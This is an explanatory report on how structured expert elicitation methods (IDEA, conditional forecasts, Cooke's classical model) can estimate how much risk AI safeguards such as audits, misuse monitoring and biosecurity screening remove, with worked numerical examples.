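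The European panel rejected reliance on self-regulation, while the American panel preferred voluntary standards, probably in part because Europeans already had an AI Act to enforce and Americans had no equivalent federal law. But the two panels may disagree less than it seems. Ojanen and colleagues asked the European panel what the EU should do about self-regulation, not what it would do, and found that the Europeans also doubted that the policies they wanted would happen. An American who considers voluntary standards the best available option may still think them a poor substitute for regulation.

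The panels also differed in size and membership. In a panel of 24, three or four people changing their minds could move a category several places if the scores were close. The American experts had three rounds to hear objections, whereas respondents to the other two surveys gave only their initial views. The near-unanimous support for audits in the GovAI survey might have weakened if a Delphi had followed and people had read about the difficulties.

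The three studies differ in all these ways at once, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed. A fairer test would ask the same panel four questions about one precisely described audit law: how much it would reduce risk if it worked, how likely it is to work if a legislature passes it, how likely a legislature is to pass it, and whether the legislature should pass it. If the panel gave low ratings only on the third question, its doubts would be about the politics of passing the law rather than about auditing itself.

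Answers about politics also go out of date quickly. The Illinois audit law shows that at least one American legislature has since found mandatory audits feasible, which fits Romanosky and colleagues' conclusion that progress might depend on the states. At the federal level, the podcast host Rob Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate in November 2026. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, and he sees signs of very large majorities for whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting to Congress.

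A strong law could still fail, because overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. The panel's forecast also covered five to ten years, so it is too early to call it wrong. But the experts answered more than a year before Romanosky and colleagues published their report in March 2026. Anyone who cites the report on what Congress will accept should therefore give the date of the answers, not the publication date.

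## How does the IDEA protocol turn opinions into estimates?

In the IDEA protocol, experts answer with numbers and say how sure they are. Ratings are harder to interpret, because an expert who gives audits 4 out of 5 could expect an auditor to catch a tenth of serious problems or half of them.

The protocol began as a way to improve the Australian government's biosecurity decisions, according to Hemming and Burgman's *Who to Trust?* *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*, a fuller manual by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2017), describes it as a modified Delphi procedure that organisers can run remotely on a modest budget.

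### From private guesses to a pooled estimate

In the *Investigate* stage, each expert studies the question alone and sends the facilitator a private estimate, usually with reasons. The facilitator then shows the group a chart of the estimates, without names, and their average.

In the *Discuss* stage, the experts talk about the chart. The facilitator asks people with unusually high or low answers to explain them, makes sure everyone has understood the question the same way, and looks for evidence some experts have missed. For example, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, had people predict how many crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, divers would count per survey tow at one reef. The true figure was 0.14. One participant answered 60, which would have raised the average of a group of ten by about six starfish,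 but noticed the mistake during the discussion and changed it to 0.6. Another had thought the reef was near a different town.

In the *Estimate* stage, everyone answers again in private, and people who still believe their first answer can keep it. Finally, in the *Aggregate* stage, the analyst combines the second answers with a formula, which is often a simple average.

IDEA takes the private answers, the repeated rounds and the feedback from Delphi. IDEA participants can question each other directly, whereas Delphi panellists only read each other's reasons. IDEA organisers don't aim for consensus. If half the group still says 10 per cent and the other half 50 per cent after an hour of discussion, the organisers record both views.

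A confident or senior person can dominate a direct discussion. Hemming and colleagues limited this by running the discussion over email for ten days, with the facilitator collecting and circulating the comments. A panel that included lab staff could do the same, so that a researcher could describe what goes wrong in audits without colleagues or competitors knowing who wrote it.

### Why experts answer four questions instead of one

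Suppose a panel has to estimate the share of serious AI incidents that an external audit would have flagged before the model's release. Each expert answers four questions, here with one expert's replies:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible value? 5 per cent.
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible value? 40 per cent.
3. What is your best guess? 15 per cent.
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values? 70 per cent.

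The last question is there because people usually make a range too narrow when an analyst asks for one they are 80 per cent sure of. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) compared this approach with the four-question version, in which experts choose their own range and then say how confident they are in it. Across three studies of health specialists and ecologists, ranges that should have held the true value 80 per cent of the time did so 68 per cent of the time. The four-question version probably reduced overconfidence, although the data are consistent with anything from a negligible improvement to a large one.

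Experts give their lowest and highest values before their best guess because someone who has just said "15 per cent" may stick close to that number when setting the limits. Starting with the extremes should make them think about what could make audits nearly useless or surprisingly good.

This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments in which 550 members of the public gave their best guess either first or last. The order made a statistically significant difference in only one of nine tests, and it didn't affect how well people's confidence matched their results. The average error was lower in all nine comparisons when the best guess came last, by between 0.6 and 3.8 percentage points. Asking for the limits first takes no extra work and may help slightly,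 but organisers shouldn't expect much from it.

### Rescaling and pooling the answers

The experts will have chosen different levels of confidence, so the analyst converts all their ranges to the same level before comparing them. The usual method stretches or shrinks each side of the range in proportion. To convert the expert's range from 70 to 90 per cent confidence, the analyst calculates

lowest: 15 − (15 − 5) × 90/70 ≈ 2 per cent,

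highest: 15 + (40 − 15) × 90/70 ≈ 47 per cent.

With two more invented experts, the panel might look like this:

| Expert | Lowest | Highest | Best guess | Confidence | Range at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 40% | 15% | 70% | 2% to 47% |
| B | 20% | 60% | 35% | 80% | 18% to 63% |
| C | 2% | 20% | 8% | 60% | 0% to 26% |
| Simple average | | | 19% | | 7% to 45% |

Expert C's lower limit comes out at −1 per cent, so the analyst sets it to zero. The pooled estimate is that an audit would have flagged about 19 per cent of the incidents, with a range from 7 to 45 per cent.

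The stretching is a convenient approximation. It widened expert A's range by 29 per cent, but if A's uncertainty followed a bell curve, the range would need to grow by about 59 per cent. Hemming and colleagues defend the simple method, arguing that more elaborate ones make little difference to the charts or the discussion. Experts also see their converted ranges before the second round and can change them if they look wrong. The safest approach is to convert to a level close to the ones experts gave, and Hemming and colleagues used 80 per cent.

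A more serious problem is that averaging the limits hides disagreement. Suppose one expert is sure that the answer is between 5 and 15 per cent, and another is sure that it is between 75 and 85. The average range is 40 to 50 per cent, which is as narrow as each expert's own range, yet both experts are sure the answer is outside it.

In slides on *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, Hemming warns that averaging limits in this way tends to give overconfident results. She cites an analysis in which the method passed a test of statistical accuracy in only 18 of 33 studies. An analyst can instead average the experts' probabilities, which keeps both views in the result, or use the performance weights of Cooke's classical model. A decision-maker should see the individual answers as well as the average, whatever the formula.

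The four questions don't specify whether a "best guess" means the most likely value or the middle of the expert's range of possibilities, and they don't cover how the remaining probability is spread outside the limits. However well the answers are averaged, an analyst who needs a full probability distribution has to ask more questions or make assumptions.

When the quantity is itself the probability of a single event, such as an audit of a particular model finding a serious fault, experts usually give only the lowest plausible probability, the highest and their best guess. They don't add a confidence level for the range because it would be hard to interpret. The audit will either find a fault or not, and neither result would show whether the "true" probability was inside the range. The width of the range still shows how firmly the expert holds the view.

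### Does the second round improve the estimates?

Researchers have tested IDEA on questions whose answers later became known. In *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (2017), Hanea, McBride and colleagues used it to forecast geopolitical events. It did well compared with a simple average of estimates and with a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as a forecast. Hanea and colleagues credit the discussion with clearing up ambiguous wording and spreading knowledge. Some results were not statistically significant, possibly because the study was too small.

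The test on Australia's Great Barrier Reef shows more clearly that the improvement came from participants revising their guesses. Hemming and colleagues randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups and asked them to predict 14 measurements, including water temperature and the commercial catch of coral trout. They could score only 13, because the agency that counted stranded turtles changed its methods. Of the 58 people who completed both rounds, 44 changed at least one best guess, and 36 of those 44 became more accurate overall.

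The groups' ranges also improved. The median group's 80 per cent ranges contained the true value 69 per cent of the time before the discussion and 77 per cent afterwards, which is close to the ideal of 80 per cent. With only 13 questions, however, that improvement is a single question, from nine to ten.

Averaging helped more than discussion did. On the error scale that Hemming and colleagues used, the median individual scored 0.042 in the first round and the median group 0.032, so averaging cut the error by about a quarter. In the second round, the group score fell to 0.027. When a group's best estimate changed, it improved only about half the time, so a few large corrections, like the one from 60 starfish to 0.6, may explain much of the gain. No control group answered twice without discussion, so, as with Delphi, some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question again.

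In the reef study, neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy. Pooling all 58 participants' estimates also did no better than the average group of five to nine. If this holds for AI, organisers don't need dozens of famous experts, but they should invite more people than they need, since about a quarter of the reef participants dropped out between rounds.

The largest tests come from repliCATS, a project in which groups use IDEA to predict whether published findings in the social sciences will hold up when other researchers repeat the study. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) had five groups of five people judge 25 findings that other researchers had already retested. For 84 per cent of the findings, the average forecast was on the right side of 50 per cent.

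After discussion, 254 of the 625 individual judgements improved, 121 got worse and 250 stayed the same. The improved ones moved 13 percentage points in the right direction on average, and the others moved 11 points in the wrong direction. Averaged over all the judgements, the net shift towards the truth was

(254 × 13 − 121 × 11) ÷ 625 ≈ 3 points.

The participants also had an advantage that a panel on AI safety would lack, because the results of the retests were already public and most participants worked in psychology, the field that most of the findings came from. Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, warn that some participants may have known the answers. Wintle and colleagues left out findings that had been in the news, and the facilitators asked anyone who knew a result to stay out of the discussion, but they could still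 give the right answer in private.

The protocol did less well in later tests on findings that nobody had yet retested. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) collected judgements on claims from early research on the pandemic. Other teams then retested 29 of these claims with large enough samples. After discussion, experienced participants were right 61 per cent of the time, slightly less often than before it, while beginners were right 69 per cent of the time, slightly more often than before. Since 19 of the 29 claims held up, someone who predicted success every time would have been right 66 per cent of the time. A different group of forecasters, who answered a simple survey without any discussion, were right 72 per cent of the time.

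Mody and colleagues checked repliCATS forecasts against 37 retests in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (2026). The forecasts were right for 68 per cent of the retests, compared with 73 per cent for a prediction market. With so few retests, the gap between IDEA and the market could easily be chance. Guessing would probably have done worse, since only about half of the 164 papers retested in the wider research programme held up (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026).

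IDEA is therefore most likely to help when experts might misread a question or hold different pieces of the evidence. The discussion is less likely to help when they all lack the same information, as in the early months of the pandemic. Questions about AI safety measures have both problems. Experts can agree on what "audit" means by discussing it, but they will still lack data on what audits prevent.

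### An early trial on AI risk

Researchers began applying IDEA to AI through work on cyberattacks. AI developers often report how well a model does on a set of test problems, but these scores don't measure how much harm the model could cause. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study that tested whether experts could use such scores to estimate that harm.

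In one study, experts estimated how likely a criminal group attacking a large company was to succeed at one step, creating the malicious software. They started from a 25 per cent chance of success without AI, a figure that professional forecasters had supplied. They then gave a new estimate for each of five test problems of increasing difficulty, assuming each time that that problem was the hardest one the group's AI model could solve.

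Murray and colleagues invited 20 experts, of whom 11 accepted and seven answered every question. The researchers excluded the answers of two people who had misunderstood the question. The experts worked in two separate groups during a two-hour online workshop. For each test problem, they had seven and a half minutes to read and make an estimate, five to discuss it, and two and a half to revise it. They gave single probabilities, without the lowest and highest values that IDEA normally includes.

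The experts thought that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25 per cent to between 30 and 35 per cent. For a model that could solve the hardest problem, the two groups disagreed sharply. One group's final answers were 70, 70 and 75 per cent, and both remaining members of the other group said 38 per cent. The average was

(70 + 70 + 75 + 38 + 38) ÷ 5 ≈ 58 per cent,

which is at least 12 points away from every answer.

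Each group had settled on its own argument. One reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a capable model would help them a lot. The other thought the test problems were too neat to be good evidence about real attacks, which involve many connected difficulties. If Murray and colleagues had run only one group, they would have seen close agreement and might have taken it as a sign that the estimates were accurate. Running two groups exposed the disagreement, and having each group read the other's argument before the final estimates might have helped to resolve it.

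The pilot also showed how much the answers depended on details that the question left out. Experts wanted to know how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the problem every time or had solved it once. Murray and colleagues noticed that people were making different assumptions about these details, and concluded that the scenario needed to be more specific and the experts needed more time. Some participants also felt drawn to raise their estimate with each problem because the problems came in order of difficulty. Organisers could reduce this effect by shuffling the problems.

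The pilot's percentages have little value because they come from only five experts with usable responses and describe models that are now well out of date. The pilot is more useful as a trial run of the method.

### Asking about a measure instead of a risk

Murray and colleagues' experts rated a danger, not a safeguard. To rate a safeguard, an organiser could keep the same attack and the same AI model and have each expert make two estimates:

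- How likely is the attack to succeed if the developer does not monitor its model for misuse?
- How likely is it to succeed if the developer does monitor the model, to a standard described in writing, and everything else stays the same?

If an expert puts the risk at 40 per cent without monitoring and 30 per cent with it, the expert thinks monitoring would remove 10 percentage points, or a quarter of the risk.

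The organiser should also ask directly for the lowest and highest plausible reduction, rather than calculate them from the two ranges. Suppose the expert's ranges are 30 to 50 per cent without monitoring and 20 to 40 per cent with it. Subtracting the extremes would suggest that monitoring could lower the risk by as much as 30 percentage points or raise it by as much as 10. But the expert may be certain that monitoring helps and unsure only about the attackers' skill, which would raise or lower both estimates together.

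The audit question from the worked example needs similar care. A version that somebody could eventually check might be: "Of the serious incidents that developers report to California in 2027, for what percentage would a four-week audit with full access to the model have identified the cause before release?" Independent auditors could later test the original models without knowing what had gone wrong. The question should cover only models that had not been through such an audit. Otherwise, better audits would look less useful, because the faults that auditors found and companies fixed would never cause incidents.

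Researchers have continued to apply IDEA to AI, but apparently not yet to safety measures. In *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues*, a 2025 study of AI and national security, 33 participants proposed and scored emerging issues. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains how to use IDEA to quantify each step of a larger risk model. Experts give written reasons for their estimates and discuss mainly their largest disagreements. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes using this approach with nine cybersecurity experts, chosen largely because they were available. These experts answered all four questions each time, unlike those in the pilot.

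That study also shows how quickly the work adds up. One of its models, of ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, has ten uncertain factors, and the experts had to estimate each at five levels of AI ability. With four numbers per estimate, each expert had to supply

10 × 5 × 4 = 200 numbers,

plus a written reason for each of the 50 estimates.

A panel that used IDEA for everything in Uuk and colleagues' survey would have to answer 108 questions, one for each combination of 27 measures and four risks. The repliCATS groups took about half an hour per question, so at that pace the panel would need 54 hours. An organiser could more sensibly use a quick survey to choose five or six measures, then have the experts describe them precisely and estimate their effects.

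## Can experts say how much risk a measure removes?

An expert who estimates the risk with and without a measure, such as misuse monitoring, makes two conditional forecasts, which are estimates of an outcome assuming something else happens.

Some of the danger usually existed before AI, and a measure aimed at AI can't be expected to remove that part. An analyst can therefore compare the reduction with the risk that AI added, using a baseline forecast of the risk without AI's contribution:

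share of added risk removed = (risk without the measure − risk with it) ÷ (risk without the measure − baseline).

A share of 100 per cent means the measure removes all the risk that AI added, zero means it has no effect, and a negative share means it increases the risk. The share can exceed 100 per cent if a measure meant for AI also reduces the risk that existed before AI.

### Epidemics with and without safeguards

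In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) collected forecasts of this kind from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with a record of accurate forecasting. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The forecasters estimated how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000.

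The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent a year, or about one such epidemic every 330 years. It rose to 1.5 per cent assuming AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The researchers found that models could already do this.

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, describes two sets of safeguards that were tested against a different scenario, in which AI had enabled half of all non-experts to complete a dangerous laboratory task. The median expert put the annual risk in that scenario at 1.25 per cent without the safeguards and 0.4 per cent with them. Under the first set, developers would have to keep the most advanced models' internal files private and protect the models against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring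 its restrictions. Under the second, major economies would require companies that make genetic material to order to screen their customers and orders.

With these figures, the share of added risk removed is

(1.25 − 0.4) ÷ (1.25 − 0.3) = 0.85 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 89 per cent.

The study's abstract mentions the 1.5 per cent and the 0.4 per cent but not the 1.25, so readers could easily pair the wrong numbers. They would then get 92 per cent. The error is small here, but it could be large with other figures.

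The forecasts improve on Saeri and colleagues' Delphi, which left its "pragmatic mitigations" unnamed, because the experts knew which safeguards they were judging. But the 0.4 per cent is for the whole package, so it doesn't separate the effect of screening from that of the protections on the models. The package is also demanding, since a single developer would break one of its conditions by publishing the files of an equally capable model.

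The baseline also needs care. The 0.3 per cent is the experts' overall forecast for 2028, which should already include some chance that AI acquires the dangerous ability by then. Suppose an expert put that chance at 10 per cent. The risk *without* the ability, *b*, would then have to satisfy

0.3 = 0.1 × 1.25 + 0.9 × *b*,

so *b* is about 0.19 per cent, and the share of added risk removed falls from 89 to about 80 per cent. Most of the experts thought such abilities would arrive between 2030 and 2040, so their own correction might be smaller than this. A survey could avoid the problem by asking directly for the risk if AI gave no help at all.

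Most of these experts had worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, but forecasting the risk with safeguards in place depends partly on how well an AI company can stop jailbreaks, which biologists have no particular reason to know.

### Splitting a risk into steps

One way around this is decomposition: the analyst splits a risk into steps and has experts estimate each one. To estimate a measure's effect, the analyst then changes only the estimates for the steps it affects. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray and colleagues split a risk into the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm a successful attempt does. They split the number of attempts further into the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker, and they break down the chance of success by stage of the attack.

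In an invented example, a criminal group attacking a company has to write malicious software, get it into the company's network and do serious damage before anyone shuts it down. The safety measure is a monitoring system that makes an AI developer's model less useful for writing the software.

| | Write the software | Get it in | Do serious damage | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 20% | 25% | 40% | 2% |
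| AI, no monitoring | 50% | 30% | 40% | 6% |
| AI with monitoring | 30% | 30% | 40% | 3.6% |

The last column is the product of the other three, so for an unmonitored model it is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.06. Monitoring removes

(6 − 3.6) ÷ (6 − 2) = 60 per cent

of the risk that AI added. A specialist in AI misuse could supply the first column and a network engineer the second, and neither would need to know the other's field.

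Multiplying the steps also multiplies their errors. If each of the three estimates is a quarter too high, the product is too high by a factor of

1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.95,

or nearly double. In a model with ten steps, the same bias would inflate the answer about ninefold. Errors that are independent of each other partly cancel, and the typical error would then be a factor of about 1.5 for three steps and 2 for ten. But experts who overrate attackers in one step will probably overrate them in the next.

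The share of added risk that a measure removes is less sensitive to errors than the risk itself. Suppose the true chance of doing serious damage is 20 per cent instead of 40. Every figure in the last column halves, so monitoring removes 1.2 percentage points instead of 2.4, but that is still 60 per cent of the added risk. An error in a step that neither the measure nor AI affects cancels out when the share is calculated.

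A less obvious mistake is to leave the probabilities of later steps unchanged when the measure changes who reaches them. Each probability in the chain has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded. With monitoring in place, the groups that still manage to write the software will tend to be more skilled and therefore better at getting into networks. If their chance at the second step is 40 per cent instead of 30, the total risk with monitoring is 4.8 per cent, and the share removed falls from 60 to about 47 per cent. Blocked attackers may also switch to another company's model, in which case the probability of the first step hardly changes.

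Murray and colleagues list other things their simplified models leave out. For instance, the models treat the number of attackers and the chance of success as unrelated, but more criminals might attempt an attack if it were more likely to succeed. A safeguard that made success less likely would then also discourage people from trying, so it would reduce risk by more than its effect on a single attempt suggests.

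### Narrow questions or one broad one?

Murray and colleagues think experts find narrow questions easier than being asked directly for the final answer, which requires them to consider many factors at once. The answers to narrow questions also show where a safeguard would do the most good and which uncertain step deserves more research.

They could also make a wrong number easier to spot. In one test, Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities to review, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. A reviewer probably couldn't catch an error so precisely in a single figure for total annual damage. But with only one reviewer, the test doesn't show how often experts would notice smaller errors.

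An analyst who splits a step into specific routes will miss some of the routes that real attackers use. An expert who has watched many attacks may know roughly how often they succeed without being able to list every route. Murray and colleagues also warn that experts answering narrow questions may each picture a different mechanism, so that the combined estimate describes no attack that could happen. They avoid splitting a step when choosing the pieces would introduce more error than estimating the step directly. An expert may also need up to a month of part-time work to complete one model.

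Narrow questions can also hide disagreement. If experts agree on every step but would disagree about the total, they probably disagree about the model, which the organisers built. The organisers can check for this by also asking each expert to forecast the total directly and compare it with the product of their steps. An expert whose steps multiply to 6 per cent but whose direct answer is 20 per cent has either misjudged a step or thought of something the model lacks. Either would be worth knowing before anyone uses the figures to choose a safeguard.

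### An effect, or a different kind of world?

A conditional forecast can be perfectly accurate and still mislead someone choosing a measure. Imagine a law that does nothing, and two equally likely governments. A cautious government would face a 1 per cent risk and has an 80 per cent chance of passing the law. A careless one would face a 3 per cent risk and has a 20 per cent chance of passing it. An observer who learns only that the law passed should expect a risk of

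0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 3% = 1.4%,

and one who learns that it didn't pass should expect

0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 3% = 2.6%.

The useless law appears to cut the risk almost in half because cautious governments are more likely to adopt it. The biosecurity forecasts could have a similar problem. A forecaster who imagines every major economy screening orders for genetic material may also imagine governments that cooperate on disease surveillance, and lower the forecast for both reasons.

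The error can also make a measure look worse than it is. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the blogger Dynomight gives the example of a climate treaty that has no effect but that voters demand once emissions have risen. Emissions would then be higher in worlds with the treaty than in worlds without it, so the treaty would look harmful. A law to pause AI development might look harmful for the same reason if legislators would pass it only after a frightening accident.

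A survey can ask experts to leave such clues out. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a sister study from the same institute, asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 proven forecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, then asked most of them how various policies would change it. Respondents were to count only what a policy would cause. For an arms-control treaty, they were to include the effect of limiting the number of weapons, but not the good relations implied by signing it.

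Nobody can be sure that respondents separated a measure's effect from what its adoption would signal, but their written reasons offer some evidence. The median participant in the nuclear study wrote about 4,200 words. An expert who justifies a lower forecast by describing how a treaty limits weapons is probably estimating the treaty's effect, while one who writes "because this would mean tensions had eased" is treating the treaty as a sign of lower risk.

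The economist Robin Hanson, who has long promoted markets in conditional forecasts, thinks the problem is real but usually small. In *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that the two kinds of forecast differ only when decision-makers act on information that the forecasters lack. In the example of the useless law, a forecaster who knew that the government was cautious would put the risk at 1 per cent with or without the law. Organisers can therefore reduce the distortion by describing the same political background in both questions.

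Hanson also suggests randomly rejecting about 5 per cent of the proposals that would otherwise have passed. Forecasters could then estimate what happens without a measure, knowing that its absence might be due to chance rather than to something the decision-makers knew. A funder choosing between similar grants might try this, but a parliament seems much less likely to reject one in 20 AI laws at random.

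### Very small probabilities

Few people have any feel for the difference between 0.03 and 0.3 per cent, although the second is ten times the first. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey that asked 77 forecasters and specialists a similar question about a human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median answer was again 0.3 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, or from one outbreak in 20,000 years to one in 100. A quarter of the respondents gave even lower answers.

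Three months later, 65 of them answered again after seeing each other's forecasts and the results of a relevant laboratory trial. The range of answers was notably narrower, and the median was 0.2 per cent. They may have learned from the new evidence, or, as in a Delphi, some may have moved their answers towards those of the group.

Decision-makers can often use experts' estimates of the proportion of risk a measure would remove, even if they don't trust the estimates of the risk itself. If the biosecurity experts' figures were all ten times too high, the true risks would be 0.03, 0.125 and 0.04 per cent, and the safeguards would still remove 89 per cent of the added risk. People who disagree widely about the size of a risk can also give fairly similar estimates of the proportion removed. The median nuclear expert put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent and the median forecaster at 1 per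 cent, but the experts thought six policies together would cut the risk by 50 per cent and the forecasters thought 42 per cent. The median reductions in absolute terms were much further apart, at 2 and 0.3 percentage points.

Deciding whether a measure is worth its cost requires the absolute levels of risk as well as the ratio between them. The epidemic safeguards lower the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points. Each such epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, so the safeguards would save at least 850 lives a year on average. If the estimated risk levels are all ten times too high, the ratio stays the same but the minimum falls to 85 lives a year. A government could reasonably accept an expensive screening law in the first case and not in the second.

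The share of added risk removed is also sensitive to small errors in forecasts near the baseline. If the median forecast with safeguards had been 0.5 per cent instead of 0.4, the share would have been 79 per cent. An organiser could ask experts directly what fraction of the added risk would remain, as well as calculating it from their forecasts, and query any large mismatch.

### Why single effects don't add up

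The nuclear study is useful here because its respondents judged the six policies both separately and together.

| Policy | Experts' median cut in risk | Forecasters' median cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network | 25% | 15% |
| Reviews to prevent accidental use | 20% | 10% |
| Limits on AI in nuclear command | 20% | 7% |
| Ratifying the nuclear test ban | 10% | 5% |
| Ending the US president's sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% |
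| Ending production of material for weapons | 9% | 3% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% |

The experts' separate cuts add up to 94 per cent, which would leave almost no risk. Adding is clearly wrong, because a second policy can only reduce the risk that the first one leaves. If each policy cut the remaining risk by its own percentage, the fraction left would be

0.75 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.91 ≈ 0.35,

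a cut of about 65 per cent. The experts said 50, which suggests that they expected the policies to overlap, for example because a crisis hotline and a review of false alarms could both stop the same accidental war. The forecasters' separate cuts multiply to about 36 per cent, less than the 42 per cent they gave for the package, so there is no sign that they expected any overlap.

AI safeguards probably overlap a good deal. Suppose that monitoring and customer screening would each remove 60 per cent of some added risk alone, and 80 per cent together. Whichever comes second removes only another 20 percentage points. An analyst could split the credit evenly and give each measure 40, but that figure doesn't help anyone make a decision. A regulator who already requires screening needs to know that monitoring would remove another 20 points. The people running the panel should therefore tell the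 experts which measures are already in force and ask how much more risk one additional measure would remove.

### Medians that don't fit together

Another weakness of comparing medians is that the middle expert on one question may not be the middle expert on the next. Here are three invented experts whose medians nearly match the published biosecurity figures.

| | Baseline | Without safeguards | With safeguards | Share removed |
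|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 50% |
| Expert B | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Expert C | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 50% |
| Median of each column | 0.3% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 50% |

The first three medians imply that the safeguards remove (1.2 − 0.4) ÷ (1.2 − 0.3) ≈ 89 per cent of the added risk, but two of the three experts think they remove only half. The 89 per cent calculated from the real study could be misleading in the same way. It might be close to what a typical expert believed, but we can't tell from the medians alone.

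In the nuclear study, the mismatch could affect where a funder puts its money. The median expert gave both the communications network and the reviews a 15 per cent chance of adoption. If a non-profit had $500 million to campaign for one of them, the medians rose to 25 per cent for the network and 30 per cent for the reviews. Multiplying the extra chance of adoption by the cut in risk gives

network: (25% − 15%) × 25% = 2.5%,

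reviews: (30% − 15%) × 20% = 3%,

so the reviews look like the better buy, even though the network would do more good once adopted. But Williams and colleagues also calculated how many times likelier each nuclear expert thought the money would make adoption. The median answers were 1.4 times for the network and 1.5 for the reviews. Those would raise the chances only to 21 and 22.5 per cent:

network: (21% − 15%) × 25% = 1.5%,

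reviews: (22.5% − 15%) × 20% = 1.5%.

The advantage has disappeared, and the only thing that changed was which median went into the sum.

The remedy is to calculate the share separately for each expert and then pool the results. Murray and colleagues do the same when they combine the steps of a cyberattack. Each run of their simulation uses estimates from only one expert, so it never combines one person's optimism about the first step with another's pessimism about the third. Some experts will have no usable share, because they think AI adds no risk and the formula would divide by zero. The results should still include their answers, which are important for the regulator in judging whether the measure is needed.

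## How does Cooke's classical model decide whose judgement counts?

After collecting the experts' estimates, an analyst has to decide how much weight to give each expert. A simple average gives the same weight to an expert whose ranges usually contain the truth and one whose ranges usually miss it. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model in the 1980s to tell such experts apart by testing them. Analysts have since used it to study nuclear accidents, volcanoes, contaminated food and melting ice sheets.

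The test consists of calibration questions, to which the analyst knows or will soon know the answers. Experts answer them in the same form as the target questions, which the panel was set up to answer. For each question, they give a low value, a median and a high value, which they think the true answer has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance, respectively, of falling below. Experts can do well without knowing the exact answers if they judge accurately how uncertain to be.

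### Measuring accuracy

The three values divide the possible answers into four bins: below the low value, from there to the median, from the median to the high value, and above the high value. If an expert's probabilities are right, the true answers to many questions should fall in the four bins with frequencies

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

The analyst counts where the true answers actually fell and calls the observed fractions s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄). The relative information measures how far s is from p:

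I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄),

where ln is the natural logarithm and an empty bin adds nothing. The result is zero if the frequencies match exactly, and it grows as they diverge.

A given mismatch is stronger evidence if it comes from more questions, so the analyst multiplies I(s, p) by 2N, where N is the number of questions. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, 2N·I(s, p) roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve for how large a mismatch chance tends to produce. The expert's statistical accuracy is the probability that chance alone would produce a mismatch at least as large as the one observed. It ranges from 0, when the results hardly fit the expert's probabilities, to 1, when they fit well.

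Suppose experts A and B each answer ten calibration questions. For expert A, one true answer falls in the lowest bin, four in each of the middle bins and one in the highest, so the statistic is

2 × 10 × [2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45)] ≈ 0.89,

which gives an accuracy of about 0.83. Expert B is overconfident, and the true answers fall 3, 2, 2, 3. Six of the ten lie outside ranges that should have missed only one. The statistic is about 15.0 and the accuracy about 0.002.

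The score falls faster and faster as the misses add up:

| True answers in the four bins | Outside the expert's range | Statistic | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 1, 4, 4, 1 (expert A) | 2 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 (expert B) | 6 | 15.0 | 0.002 |
| 4, 1, 1, 4 | 8 | 27.3 | 0.000005 |

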